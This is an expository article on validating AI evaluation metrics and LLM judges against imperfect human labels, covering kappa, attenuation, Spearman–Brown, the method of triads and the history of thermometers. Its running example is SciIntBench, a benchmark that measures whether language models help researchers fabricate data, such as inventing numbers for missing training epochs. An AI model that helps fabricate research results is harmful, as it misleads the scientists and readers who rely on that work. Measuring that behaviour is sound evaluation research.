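# Validating AI Evaluation Metrics Against Fallible Labels, and When a Metric Can Be More Accurate Than the Labels

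## How an evaluation metric is validated, and what the labels leave out

An AI evaluation metric is a procedure that assigns scores or classes to an AI system's outputs, such as a number for the quality of a translation or a verdict on whether a chatbot's answer is harmful. Human grading is slow and expensive, so developers hand much of it to software, and increasingly to another language model, called a judge, that follows a written rubric. Before relying on a new metric, developers normally validate it by collecting labels for a sample of outputs, from human raters or sometimes from another model, and reporting how well the metric agrees with them. The labels also contain mistakes, so when the metric and a label disagree, the label may be wrong. A metric that agrees only moderately with its labels can therefore still be more accurate than they are.

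*SciIntBench* (Meguimtsop, Pacheco and Acuna, 2026), a benchmark built to measure whether language models help researchers cheat, shows the usual procedure for validating a metric. It has 270 scenarios, including one in which a researcher's training run stopped five epochs short and the researcher wants numbers for the missing epochs. Each scenario is worded in five ways. Four ask for help with misconduct, from blatant to well disguised, and a benign one asks for help with honest reporting. Sixteen models answered every prompt, producing 21,600 responses. Two language models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, judged whether the responses complied or refused. To check the judges, three people independently labelled a sample of 1,000 responses, of which 997 were usable.

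Any two of the three people agreed with each other on 90.5% to 93.2% of the responses. GPT-5.5 agreed with their majority verdict on 90.8% of the responses, and Claude Opus 4.7 agreed with it on 91.5% of the 973 cases for which it returned a readable verdict. On Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement expected by chance, the people scored between 0.852 and 0.894 with each other, and the two AI judges scored 0.857 and 0.868 against the majority verdict. Each judge therefore agreed with the majority about as well as the people agreed with each other, and Meguimtsop and colleagues then used GPT-5.5 for their main results.

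### Construct, criterion, metric and outcome

The *construct* is the property the researchers care about, here whether a response gives real help with misconduct. Nobody observes it directly. The *metric* is the procedure being validated, here GPT-5.5 with its grading instructions. The *criterion* is the set of labels they check the metric against, here the majority verdict of three people. SciIntBench has no data on *outcomes*, which are later or independent facts that the construct should predict, such as whether a person who received the response went on to submit a paper with invented numbers.

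Even the definition of what is being measured can be contested. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks with a team of 29 experts. Most of the benchmark papers defined the concept being measured, but the reviewers judged 47.8% of those definitions to be contested, giving "harmlessness" as an example.

*Reliability* is the share of the variation in a set of scores that would recur if someone repeated the measurement. If someone weighs twenty people twice on the same bathroom scale and nearly all the differences between them recur, the scale is reliable. A reliable scale can still add three kilos to everyone, because adding the same amount to every reading doesn't change the differences between people. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) gives an extreme example from AI evaluation, a rule that accepts any answer containing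 "Paris" when the question asks for the capital of France. The rule always gives the same verdict on the same answer, but it accepts an answer that denies Paris is the capital.

A *validity coefficient* is the correlation between a score and the construct, or an outcome that stands in for the construct. For example, a university entrance exam's validity coefficient is the correlation between exam scores and later grades. Labels also have a validity coefficient, which is easy to forget when metrics are tested against them.

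*Random error* varies between raters or occasions, and it cancels out when enough labels are averaged. If ten people time a sprinter by hand, each stops the watch a little early or late, but the average of their times is usually more accurate than a single time. AERA's *Reliability/Precision and Errors of Measurement*, a chapter of the 2014 standards for educational and psychological tests, likewise counts differences between qualified raters as a source of error.

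*Shared error* is error that several raters, or the raters and the metric, have in common, and averaging doesn't remove it. If ten timekeepers all start their watches when they hear a pistol fired a hundred metres away, they start about 0.3 seconds late, and their average time is too short by that amount. An electronic timer triggered by a microphone at the finish line would match their average almost perfectly and have the same error. SciIntBench could contain shared error because its human labellers and AI judges used the same decision rubric. If the rubric draws the line between help and refusal in the wrong place, both will tend to make the same mistakes.

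### Reading the agreement numbers

Correlation runs from −1 to 1. It is 1 when two sets of scores rise and fall in perfect step and 0 when they show no such tendency. The common Pearson version uses the scores themselves, while Spearman's and Kendall's versions use only the order in which the scores rank the cases. Adding a constant to every score in one set changes none of them. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026), a study of how people evaluate language models, an AI judge gave outputs from GPT models an average of 3.85, compared with 3.52 from human raters, and outputs from Claude models 3.56, compared with 3.40. The judge scored both families higher than the humans did, and the gap was about twice as large for GPT. A correlation computed within either family could still be perfect, which is why the textbook chapter *Reliability and measurement error* calls correlation useless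 for assessing systematic error.

Percentage agreement is simpler, but it depends heavily on the mix of cases. If 90 of 100 answers are harmless, a judge that marks every answer harmless agrees with correct labels 90% of the time and has detected nothing. Jacob Cohen's worry, as McHugh recounts it, was that raters who do not know the answer will guess, and some of their guesses will coincide. His kappa takes the observed agreement, subtracts the agreement that the two raters would reach by chance given how often each uses each label, and divides by the most that could have been left:

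κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The lazy judge scores 0 on this scale, and perfect agreement scores 1. The breakdown of the SciIntBench audit by wording shows how much percentage agreement and kappa can differ. Each cell gives percentage agreement, with kappa in parentheses where it applies.

| Wording of the request | All three people unanimous | GPT-5.5 with human majority | Claude Opus 4.7 with human majority | The two judges with each other |
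|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most Overt | 79.5% | 87.5% (0.616) | 88.2% (0.594) | 96.3% (0.875) |
| Overt | 92.5% | 93.0% (0.858) | 95.5% (0.908) | 96.9% (0.937) |
| Covert | 77.2% | 77.7% (0.545) | 76.6% (0.527) | 92.4% (0.846) |
| Most Covert | 94.0% | 96.5% (0.910) | 97.4% (0.934) | 96.7% (0.919) |
| Benign | 98.0% | 99.0% (0.870) | 98.5% (0.792) | 99.0% (0.820) |

Claude Opus 4.7 has higher percent agreement on Benign requests than on Overt ones (98.5% against 95.5%) but a lower kappa (0.792 against 0.908). Models help with nearly every benign request, so two raters would agree there about 93% of the time by chance, and a few disagreements lower kappa a lot. On Overt requests, chance agreement is near 50%.

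The overall kappa of 0.857 is probably inflated. Together with 90.8% agreement, it implies a chance agreement rate of about 36%, but two raters with similar habits who choose between two labels agree by chance at least half the time. The calculation probably pooled the labels for benign and dishonest prompts, so raters got credit for telling apart two kinds of prompt that the judges' instructions had already separated. On the four dishonest wordings alone, GPT-5.5 agreed with the majority in about 88.7% of cases, which gives a kappa of roughly 0.77 if the chance rate is near one half. The human kappas are inflated in the same way, so the comparison between judges and people still holds.

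Two figures published together are not always computed on the same cases, either. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges on MT-Bench, a widely used set of paired answers with human preferences, and found that percentage agreement exceeded kappa by 34 to 41 points for every judge. They attribute the gap to chance agreement, but chance seems unlikely to explain all of it, because their percentage leaves out the pairs that people called a tie, while kappa apparently keeps them. If chance alone explained the gap for the best judge (84.9% agreement and a kappa of 0.511), the rate of chance agreement would have to be about 69%, which is hard to reconcile with labels they describe as balanced. They also found that two judges repeated their own verdicts almost perfectly but still favoured an answer because of its position. One of them, Qwen 3 8B, departed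 by 19 percentage points from the even split that an impartial judge would show when it sees every pair in both orders.

Correlation, percentage agreement and kappa are symmetrical, meaning that their values stay the same if the metric and the criterion are swapped. A low value therefore means that at least one of the two is inaccurate, but the value alone is not enough to tell which.

### Current practice

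Researchers nonetheless treat the labels as the truth when they interpret the number. Dai, Karimi and Fang (2024), in *A Critical Look at Meta-evaluating Summarisation Evaluation Metrics*, describe a widely accepted belief that a good metric should mirror human judgements. Oliva, Correia and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of a Perfect Metric*, reviewed the papers that introduced text metrics, from the translation score BLEU in 2002 to recent AI judges, and found that most justified their metrics by correlation with human judgements. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) reports that the same practice is now used for AI judges in general. Sometimes the labels come partly from AI. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026), for example, checked its judges against four people and two other language models.

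A metric's correlation with human judgements can change sharply with the type of text. Dai and colleagues cite a study in which two types of summary metric correlated with human judgements at 0.45 to 0.59 on news and at −0.03 to 0.11 on biomedical text. The metrics may fail on biomedical text, but worse labels would also lower the correlation, and the coefficients alone are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

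Many researchers do not report even how far their raters agree with each other. Caban coded 55 papers from 2022 to 2026 on the evaluation of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks in several steps with tools. Of these, 26 reported no measure of inter-rater reliability, and another five gave only a raw percentage. Eleven used a coefficient that did not fit their design, such as unweighted kappa on a five-point scale, which treats a one-point disagreement as being as serious as a four-point one. Two chose a suitable coefficient but gave no threshold or rationale for interpreting it. The remaining 11 papers, or 20%, used a suitable statistic and explained the choice.

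The count of 26 is fairly certain, but the 80% failure rate is much less so. Caban picked the papers to cover the known kinds of failure, which inflates the rate, and five of the 55 papers contain no ratings, so they had no reliability to report. Caban also had three language models repeat the coding. The four coders mostly agreed on which coefficient a paper used, but their estimates of the share of papers that fell short ranged from 60.7% to 84.4%. Bean and colleagues' broader review found similar shortcomings in benchmark papers. Only 53.4% offered any evidence that they measured what they claimed to measure, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

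Better reporting would fix only part of the problem. Agreement between raters helps measure random error in the labels, which lowers the correlation that even an excellent metric can reach. Testing specialists sometimes adjust for this effect, as the glossary of the US National Council on Measurement in Education notes. But no reliability coefficient can detect a mistake that all the raters share, because they still agree with one another.

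### Tests beyond agreement

*AutoMetrics* (Ryan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for building a metric that needs only about 80 human labels. A language model reads a description of the task and some labelled outputs, then drafts candidate criteria, each of which becomes a judge that scores outputs on that criterion. A search adds candidates from a library of 48 existing metrics and cuts the pool to 30. A regression then weights the candidates by how closely their scores follow the labels and keeps the best five. Because the regression favours candidates that follow the labels, it can presumably pick up the labellers' shared mistakes along with their insight.

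Judged only by agreement with human feedback, the results look weak. Across five tasks using the open model Qwen3-32B, the metric's Kendall correlation with that feedback ranged from 0.145 for code suggestions to 0.382 for product descriptions. Ignoring ties, this means the metric and the people ordered 57% to 69% of pairs the same way, compared with 50% expected by chance. These correlations were still higher than those of every alternative that Ryan and colleagues tried with that model.

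They then ran two checks that do not depend on the human labels. In the first, they had a language model make outputs worse, using strategies devised for each task. The metric gave the worsened version a lower score in 81.0% to 97.8% of cases on the three tasks tested. In the second, they rephrased outputs without changing their quality and confirmed that the scores changed little. The correct result in both checks is known from how the outputs were altered, but the checks cover only the kinds of damage that a language model introduces.

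The last test measured outcomes. Ryan and colleagues built a metric for an airline customer-service agent, used it to tune the agent on 25 tasks, and counted the agent's successes on 25 others. The untuned agent succeeded 60% of the time, compared with 68% after tuning on the true success signal and 72% after tuning on the metric. The two tuned results are indistinguishable, given margins of 11 and 6 points. The experiment is an example of a comparison on outcomes, but it does not compare a metric with fallible human labels, because the metric had learned from the true signal here. Ryan and colleagues also say that human judgements and their metric both only approximate "quality".

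The Covert requests in SciIntBench show why such tests matter. The two judges agreed with each other on 92.4% of the responses to those requests, but with the human majority on only about 77%. The human annotators were unanimous on 77.2%, perhaps because a Covert request asks how to present something awkward, and the answer can mix help with caution. Random error among the annotators probably explains some of the gap between the judges and the human majority, but is unlikely to explain all of it. Based on the published percentages, the annotators split two to one on about 45 Covert responses, and GPT-5.5 disagreed with the majority on about 44. Unless it sided with the minority in nearly every split vote, it also disagreed with some unanimous labels.

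In those cases, either the judges share a mistake, such as taking a scolding tone for a refusal, or the human labellers do, such as missing the harm in a polite request. A fourth labeller with the same training and rubric might well repeat any mistake the first three made. Psychologists call it the bootstraps effect when a test comes to be judged more valid than the criterion it was built on, so the second possibility is worth taking seriously. But if the metric is tested against the labels, what evidence would show that the metric is right and the labels are wrong?

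## The statistics of a metric that beats its labels

Researchers can tell from agreement figures alone that a metric is more accurate than its labels, but only if the metric's errors are unrelated to the raters' errors. The reasoning comes from classical test theory, which the psychologist Charles Spearman began in 1904 by treating every observed score as a true value plus an error. If the errors may be related, researchers need another measurement, such as an outcome.

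### Truth plus error

Suppose researchers want to score chatbot answers for harmfulness. Call the true harmfulness of an answer T, a rater's label L and the metric's score M:

L = T + rater's error

M = T + metric's error

For now, the example has only random error. Both errors average zero and are unrelated to T and to each other. *Evaluation Metrics* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) applies the same model to metrics for generated text.

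A correlation is the covariance of two scores (how far they vary together) divided by the product of their standard deviations. Because the rater's error has no relation to T, the covariance of L and T is just the variance of T. Dividing gives the rater's validity coefficient:

validity of L = SD(T) / SD(L)

The metric's validity coefficient is SD(T) / SD(M), by the same argument. The covariance of M and L is also the variance of T, because the truth is all that the two scores have in common. Therefore:

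r(M, L) = SD(T)² / (SD(M) × SD(L)) = validity of M × validity of L

If a rater has a validity of 0.60 and a metric has a validity of 0.75, they correlate at 0.60 × 0.75 = 0.45. Researchers see only the 0.45, although the metric correlates with the truth at 0.75. This lowering is called attenuation, and Udny Yule's textbook *An Introduction to the theory of statistics* pointed out that a larger sample doesn't remove it. More cases only make the estimate of 0.45 more precise.

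A second rater who is as accurate as the first would correlate with the first at 0.60 × 0.60 = 0.36, which is less than the 0.45 correlation between the metric and a rater. The metric is more accurate than one rater exactly when it correlates with raters more than two equally accurate raters correlate with each other. Researchers can check this without knowing the truth about any answer.

If the raters differ in skill, comparing the metric with one rater requires using the other as the reference. The metric is better than Ann if it agrees with Bob more than Ann does. For example, if Ann's validity is 0.50 and Bob's is 0.70, they correlate at 0.35. A metric with a validity of 0.60 correlates with Bob at 0.42, which is more than Ann does, so it is better than Ann. It correlates with Ann at 0.30, which is less than Bob does, so it is worse than Bob.

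### Why rater agreement is not a ceiling

A metric can agree with raters more than the raters agree with each other, because raters make errors and a perfect metric makes none. Many researchers believe this is impossible, and Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022), in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, found that claim in journal papers, university lectures and slides by textbook authors. Suppose two raters each have a validity of 0.60 and correlate with each other at 0.36. A perfect metric has a validity of 1, so it correlates with either rater at 1 × 0.60 = 0.60. This ceiling is the square root of the agreement between the raters, √0.36 = 0.60.

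Richie and colleagues showed this in a simulation. Two simulated raters answered yes or no with a probability that depended on one feature of the case, so they often disagreed on borderline cases. The researchers fitted a logistic regression, a standard model for yes/no data, to 1,000 of these labels and tested it on 100 new cases, then repeated this 100 times. The raters' average kappa with each other was 0.16, while the model's kappa with the raters was about 0.35. The model had learned how the probability depended on the feature and always gave the likelier answer, so it didn't reproduce the random variation in the raters' answers.

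They then varied how noisy the raters were, how much the raters differed in strictness, and how much the raters relied on a feature that the model lacked. They also tried adding noise to the model's answers. The model agreed with the raters more than the raters agreed with each other in 46 of the 54 combinations. In all eight exceptions the raters used the missing feature, and in seven the model's answers also had added noise.

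### How many raters a metric is worth

Averaging labels cancels random error, and the Spearman–Brown formula gives the size of the gain. If any two raters correlate at r, the average of k raters has this reliability:

reliability of the average = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Its square root is the validity of the average, and also the highest correlation that a perfect metric could reach with it. With r = 0.36, the formula gives:

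| Raters averaged | Validity of the average | Its correlation with the metric (validity 0.75) | Its correlation with one further rater (validity 0.60) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.36 |
| 2 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.44 |
| 3 | 0.79 | 0.59 | 0.48 |
| 5 | 0.86 | 0.64 | 0.52 |

The metric is much more accurate than one rater and slightly more accurate than the average of two, but less accurate than the average of three. Solving the formula for a validity of 0.75 shows that the metric is about as accurate as the average of 2.3 raters. A metric can therefore be more accurate than a single human rater but less accurate than the human labels, if each label is an average of several raters' scores.

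The last column shows how a common comparison makes metrics look better than they are. A metric exactly as good as one rater would correlate at 0.44 with the average of two raters, which is higher than the 0.36 between the raters themselves, but only because the average is less noisy than one rater's labels. The fair standard is a third rater's correlation with the same average.

The AI judges in SciIntBench had this advantage. They agreed with the majority of three people on about 91% of responses, while any two of the people agreed on about 92%. A fourth person of the same skill would match the majority on between 92% of responses, if mistakes cluster on a few hard cases, and 95%, if they fall evenly. By that standard, the judges did slightly worse than one person would.

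Some researchers now report the two standards separately. *How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions* (2026) estimates the level of a typical person by correlating each rater with the mean of the others, and the limit for an ideal model by taking the square root of reliability. The two can be far apart. In *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling* (2026), which studies the scoring of language learners' speech, a single rating of fluency had a reliability of 0.371, close to the 0.36 of the worked example. The formulas predict a correlation of 0.60 between one rater and the consensus of 80 raters. The measured correlation was 0.62, while a perfect scorer could have reached 0.99.

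Uto (2026), in *Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?*, applied both standards to software that grades essays. He measured agreement with quadratic weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements on a scale more than small ones. On the first essay question in a public set of student essays, the kappa between two human raters was 0.721. The kappa with the raters' combined score was 0.803 for an ordinary language-model scorer and 0.856 for a stronger one. Both scorers passed 0.777, the level Uto calculated for a scorer as accurate as one rater, but neither reached the ceiling of 0.915. Of the eight questions in the set, the ordinary scorer passed the one-rater level on only three and the stronger one on five, with slightly different target scores on most questions.

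A metric can also agree poorly with its labels and still be as good as a person. Parkinson, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing*, built a classifier that estimates from street photographs how safe a place feels. Its estimates correlated at only 0.262 with local people's average ratings of 494 images, against a ceiling of 0.737. Each image had about seven ratings. The Spearman–Brown formula, run backwards, gives a reliability of about 0.14 for a single rating, so one further person's ratings would correlate with the averages at about 0.27. The classifier and a single person are therefore both weak predictors of the average rating, and about equally good. The model of independent errors suits this case better than most, because the classifier is meant to estimate how safe people feel, and the average feeling of many residents can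 hardly be wrong about that.

### Correcting for noisy labels

If researchers know how well raters agree, they can undo the attenuation:

validity of M = r(M, L) / √r(L, L′)

Here L and L′ are the labels of two equally good raters. In the example, 0.45 / 0.60 recovers 0.75. Spearman's full correction divides by the reliabilities of both measures to estimate how strongly they would correlate if neither had random error. That correlation is the wrong one for choosing between a metric and a rater, because anyone who uses the metric also gets its random error.

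The correction is sensitive to error in the rater correlation because it divides by the square root of that estimate. With 50 labelled answers, the 95% interval around a rater correlation of 0.36 runs from about 0.09 to 0.58. Dividing the metric's 0.45 correlation with the labels by the square roots of those limits gives a validity between 0.59 and 1.5, though a correlation can't exceed 1. With 1,000 answers, the range narrows to between 0.70 and 0.82. Both ranges ignore the uncertainty in the 0.45.

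Li and Ni (2026), in *Measured or Real?*, compared two scores of how hard an image is for a neural network to learn. The scores change when the network is retrained from a different random start, so Li and Ni averaged two training runs and compared the scores within each of 100 image classes. Spearman's correction returned impossible correlations, beyond 1 or −1, in 70 of the classes. Li and Ni proved that the correction's mean squared error is infinite even when the reliabilities are estimated from separate runs, because an estimated reliability can be arbitrarily close to zero.

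Their alternative is to correct only when both reliabilities are significantly above zero, and then to divide by upper confidence bounds, which errs towards correcting too little. In simulations where the true reliability was 0.2, this cut the mean squared error from 0.105 to 0.048 with 500 cases. With 50 cases, the rule made no correction in 87% of runs and did no better than always using the raw correlation. It is therefore sensible to report the raw correlation alongside a rough ceiling when a metric has been validated on only a few dozen noisy labels.

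The ceiling itself may be a very rough estimate. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026) compared AI judges with workers' ratings averaged by occupation. The averages from random halves of the raters correlated at 0.049, which implies a reliability of 0.093 for the full averages and a ceiling of about 0.30. The reported interval for the split-half correlation, 0.010 to 0.087, would put the ceiling anywhere between 0.14 and 0.40. A judge that correlated at 0.25 with the full averages could therefore be mediocre or nearly perfect. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* calls the ceiling "assumption-dependent context", partly because the calculation mixes differences between raters with differences between the tasks sampled for each occupation.

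### When the metric repeats the raters' errors

A metric fitted to the raters' labels, or a judge that follows the same rubric as the raters, may make some of the same mistakes. The correlation then has an extra term. Writing v for validity and c for the correlation between the two errors:

r(M, L) = v(M) × v(L) + c × √(1 − v(M)²) × √(1 − v(L)²)

The lens model equation, which psychologists use to compare people's judgements with reality, has the same two-part form.

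If a metric has a validity of 0.50 and its errors correlate at about 0.22 with the rater's, the first term is 0.30 and the second is 0.15, for a total agreement of 0.45. The metric with a validity of 0.75 reached the same agreement through accuracy alone. Both metrics exceed the 0.36 between raters, so the agreement condition passes both, even though the metric with a validity of 0.50 is worse than a rater.

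Error correlations of this size occur in practice. Li and Ni found that the errors in their two difficulty scores correlated at 0.28 when both scores came from the same training run. In a simulation, an error correlation of 0.3 raised the estimated correlation by 0.15. They could remove the problem by taking the two scores from different runs. It is harder to make an AI judge's errors independent of its human raters' errors, because the judge may have learned from text and ratings by people with the same habits as the raters.

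Raters can also share errors, which makes a good metric look bad. Uto defines the true score as the average over a whole population of raters, the usual choice in classical test theory, so a mistake that every rater makes counts as part of the true score. Uto acknowledges that shared biases would put the real ceiling below his estimates.

Suppose each rater still has a validity of 0.60 for actual harmfulness, but the raters now correlate at 0.64 with each other because they share some mistakes. Each rater then correlates at √0.64 = 0.80 with the consensus of an unlimited number of raters. That consensus has a validity of 0.60 / 0.80 = 0.75, and no panel of these raters can do better.

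A metric with a validity of 0.75 and independent errors is therefore as accurate as an unlimited panel. But it correlates with each rater at only 0.45, below the 0.64 between raters, so it looks worse than a single rater. Another metric that reproduced the consensus exactly would also have a validity of 0.75, but it would correlate with each rater at 0.80. Anyone who judged the two metrics by their agreement with raters would reject the first, even though both are equally accurate.

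### Adding a third measurement

Researchers can use an outcome to distinguish the accurate metric from the one that shares the rater's errors. Suppose they can find out whether people who received the chatbot's answers later came to harm. This outcome is a poor measure of harmfulness, with a validity of 0.50, because most people ignore bad advice and some come to harm for other reasons. But its errors are unrelated to the metric's or the rater's.

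If all three measures have independent errors, each of the three correlations is a product of two validities. Multiplying two of them and dividing by the third cancels everything except the metric's validity:

v(M)² = r(M, L) × r(M, O) / r(L, O)

For the accurate metric, this gives 0.45 × 0.375 / 0.30 = 0.5625, which is 0.75². The table compares that metric with the one that shares the rater's errors.

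| | Metric with independent errors | Metric that shares the rater's errors |
|---|---|---|
| Metric's true validity | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Correlation of metric and rater | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Correlation of metric and outcome | 0.375 | 0.25 |
| Correlation of rater and outcome | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Metric's validity according to the identity | 0.75 | 0.61 |
| Rater's validity according to the identity (truly 0.60) | 0.60 | 0.73 |

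The identity overrates the worse metric, at 0.61 instead of 0.50, because shared error inflates the correlation between metric and rater, but the ranking is still right. Researchers can get the ranking just by checking whether the metric or the label correlates more strongly with the outcome. The ratio r(M, O) / r(L, O) equals v(M) / v(L) even if the metric and the rater share errors, as long as the outcome doesn't share errors with either.

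The last row is another check. A correlation of 0.36 between two raters implies a rater validity of 0.60, but the identity gives 0.73 in the right-hand column. A mismatch like this suggests that two of the measures share errors.

The main practical obstacle is sample size. Researchers would need roughly 1,300 cases with all three measurements to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 0.375 and 0.30 at the usual 5% significance level. A weaker outcome would require more cases.

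Nutrition researchers routinely use the identity, which they call the method of triads, to check how well a questionnaire about usual diet reflects what people eat. They compare the questionnaire with detailed recalls of the previous day's meals and with a biological marker, a substance measured in blood or urine. *Use of the Method of Triads in the Validation of Sodium* explains that the marker is useful because its random errors are independent of those in dietary reports.

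In *Relative Validity and Reproducibility of a Semi-quantitative Food Frequency Questionnaire*, the questionnaire's folate estimates correlated at 0.49 with the recalls and at 0.45 with the blood marker, while the recalls and the marker correlated at 0.48. The identity gives the questionnaire a validity of √(0.49 × 0.45 / 0.48) = 0.68. The study treats 0.68 as an upper limit and the direct correlation with the marker, 0.45, as a lower one. The first figure is an upper limit because someone who forgets snacks will leave them out of both the questionnaire and the recall, which raises the correlation between the two. For sodium the limits were 0.12 and 0.46, so the questionnaire's estimated validity depends almost entirely on whether the errors are independent. Sampling error can also distort the estimates, and *Systematic review of statistical approaches to quantify, or correct for, measurement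 error* warns that the method can return implausible coefficients.

Outcomes in AI evaluation can fail in the same way. If the outcome is whether a moderator later removed the chatbot's answer, the comparison favours the labels when moderators judge answers the way the raters do. It favours the AI judge if the outcome is the verdict of another language model trained on similar data.

### Yes/no labels

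Many safety labels have only two values, such as harmful or harmless. Here two measures agree when both are right or both are wrong. If their errors are independent and their accuracies are a and b, then:

agreement = a × b + (1 − a) × (1 − b)

Suppose the labels are 80% accurate. A second rater who is also 80% accurate agrees with them 68% of the time, and a metric that is 90% accurate agrees 74% of the time. A perfect metric agrees 80% of the time, because it disagrees with every wrong label. A metric that copies the labels is wrong in a fifth of cases but agrees with them every time, so a leaderboard ranked by agreement would place it above the perfect metric.

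Taking the majority label from several raters reduces the problem if their errors are independent. The majority of three such raters is right 89.6% of the time, just below the metric's 90%, and the majority of five is right 94.2% of the time.

Xu, Walder and Xu (2021), in *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers*, tried to use agreement to prove that a classifier is more accurate than people. They showed that the raters' average accuracy can't exceed roughly the square root of the share of labels on which they agree, provided that one rater being right doesn't make another less likely to be right. They also showed that a classifier's agreement with the combined labels is a lower bound on its accuracy, provided that when those labels are wrong, the classifier gives the right answer more often than it repeats the mistake. If the classifier's lower bound is above the raters' upper bound, the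 classifier is more accurate than the raters are on average.

Xu and colleagues applied this to SNLI, a set of sentence pairs that people labeled by whether one sentence follows from the other, contradicts it, or does neither. The average person could be at most 90.4% accurate, and the best classifier agreed with the combined labels 91.9% of the time. They report 99.99% confidence that this classifier is more accurate than the average person.

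That figure covers only sampling error and assumes that the classifier doesn't tend to repeat the labels' mistakes. A classifier that simply copied the labels would agree with them 100% of the time, so the supposed lower bound on its accuracy would be 100%, even though its real accuracy would be 80%. Xu and colleagues checked the assumption on tasks with known answers, such as naming the most common shape in an image. On images that people had got wrong, the weaker of two models was right 57.9% of the time. But SNLI has no known answers, and classifiers for it normally learn from labels by the same kind of annotators, so shared mistakes are much more likely there. Xu and colleagues recommend collecting a small set of true labels to check. Where none exist, statisticians can sometimes estimate the error rates of several imperfect tests from their pattern of agreement, but this also requires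 assumptions about which errors are independent.

### Two ways to beat the labels

A metric trained on a rater's labels can be more accurate than the rater because it has less random error. As Uto explains, a model trained to minimise squared error learns the average label for each kind of input, and the raters' random errors cancel in that average. This is how the logistic regression in the simulation by Richie and colleagues became more accurate than its raters. Such a metric can improve only up to the accuracy of the raters' consensus. In the example of raters who correlate at 0.64, a metric fitted to their labels could rise from one rater's validity of 0.60 to the consensus's 0.75, but more labels of the same kind would not raise it further.

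To avoid an error that the raters share, a metric needs information from outside their labels. If raters tend to mistake a polite tone for harmlessness, a judge fitted to their labels will probably learn the same mistake, even from a million labels. A metric based on whether the instructions in an answer actually work should avoid it, because that doesn't depend on tone. The outside information can also come from the designers, who might hide the author's name from an essay scorer so that it can't reproduce the graders' favouritism.

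The two advantages need different evidence. Researchers can show that a metric has less random error than a rater by recruiting a fresh panel and checking whether the metric agrees with the panel more closely than an original rater does. This test works as long as the metric doesn't share the panel's mistakes. A fresh panel can't show that the metric avoids an error common to all raters, because every case where the metric is right and the panel is wrong counts against the metric.

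## Thermometers and intelligence tests: measures that replaced the judgements behind them

People judged heat by touch before they had thermometers, and the first thermometers attracted interest because their readings roughly agreed with touch. Today, if a bath feels hotter or colder than the thermometer reads, almost everyone trusts the thermometer. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, used this history to illustrate what they called the "bootstraps" effect, in which people come to trust a test over the criterion used to validate it. The term is unrelated to bootstrap resampling, and the effect is broader than judgmental bootstrapping, which replaces a person's judgements with a statistical model fitted to them.

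Both psychologists had served on a committee of the American Psychological Association that worked out, between 1950 and 1954, what developers should investigate before publishing a test. The usual method was to correlate the test with a criterion, but for some traits the criterion was no better than the test. Cronbach and Meehl imagine a psychiatrist who rates patients for "compulsive rigidity" and a psychologist who looks for the same trait by checking whether patients count the dots in a figure. The psychiatrist rates one easy-going patient as rigid, partly because the patient leaned over to straighten a desk blotter. They argue that counting dots may be just as good a sign of rigidity as straightening blotters, and that only customary terminology made one the "test" and the other the "criterion".

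### From touch to temperature

The bootstraps passage starts with a vague concept tied to the everyday observation that some things feel hotter than others. A column of mercury turns out to rise when things feel hotter, though it doesn't look like a measure of hotness, and different observers get nearly the same result from it. Then the thermometer makes other regularities tidier. Samples of the same material melt at nearly the same reading, and the pressure of a gas rises with the reading in almost a straight line. Finally, physicists develop the kinetic theory, which describes heat as the motion of particles too small to see and explains why mercury expands when it gets hotter.

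Only the first of these findings relies on touch. Agreement between observers shows that the readings have little random error, but people would also agree on the length of the glass tube, which does not measure heat. The melting points and gas pressures are much stronger evidence, because nobody has to touch lead to see that it has melted. They are also evidence that the thermometer does not merely copy touch. Metal feels colder than wood in the same room, so an instrument that copied the errors of touch would give different readings for the two.

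Scientists had trusted thermometers over their hands for generations before the kinetic theory took shape in the nineteenth century. The thermoscope, an early thermometer, dates from the late sixteenth century, according to the Whipple Museum's *Early Thermometers and Temperature Scales*. The theory mattered more for the claim that one thing can be twice as hot as another. Skow, in *Does Temperature have a Metric Structure?*, argues that only statistical mechanics, which grew out of the kinetic theory, gives strong reasons to believe this. Earlier physics gave good reasons to rank things from colder to hotter, but only weak ones to go beyond that.

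### Checking a thermometer without a better one

The process was harder than Cronbach and Meehl's summary makes it sound. The historian and philosopher of science Hasok Chang described the difficulty in *Inventing Temperature* (2004). To find out whether mercury expands evenly as temperature rises, scientists had to measure the temperature with a thermometer they already trusted.

Makers marked each thermometer at the freezing and boiling points of water and divided the space between into equal degrees, but thermometers filled with different liquids still gave different readings between those points. When a mercury thermometer read 50, one filled with alcohol read 44 and one filled with water read 26, according to NYU's *Inventing Temperature*, a set of lecture notes on Chang's book. The sense of touch was far too crude to determine which was right.

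In 1772 the Genevan natural philosopher Jean-André De Luc tested thermometers by mixing measured amounts of hot and cold water and comparing their readings with the temperature he calculated for the mixture. When the calculated temperature was 40 degrees on his 80-degree scale, the mercury thermometer read 38.6, the alcohol one 33.7 and the water one 19.2, so he favoured mercury. But his calculation assumed that warming water by one degree takes the same amount of heat at any temperature. The chemist John Dalton rejected that assumption, and without it the calculation no longer established the mixture's true temperature.

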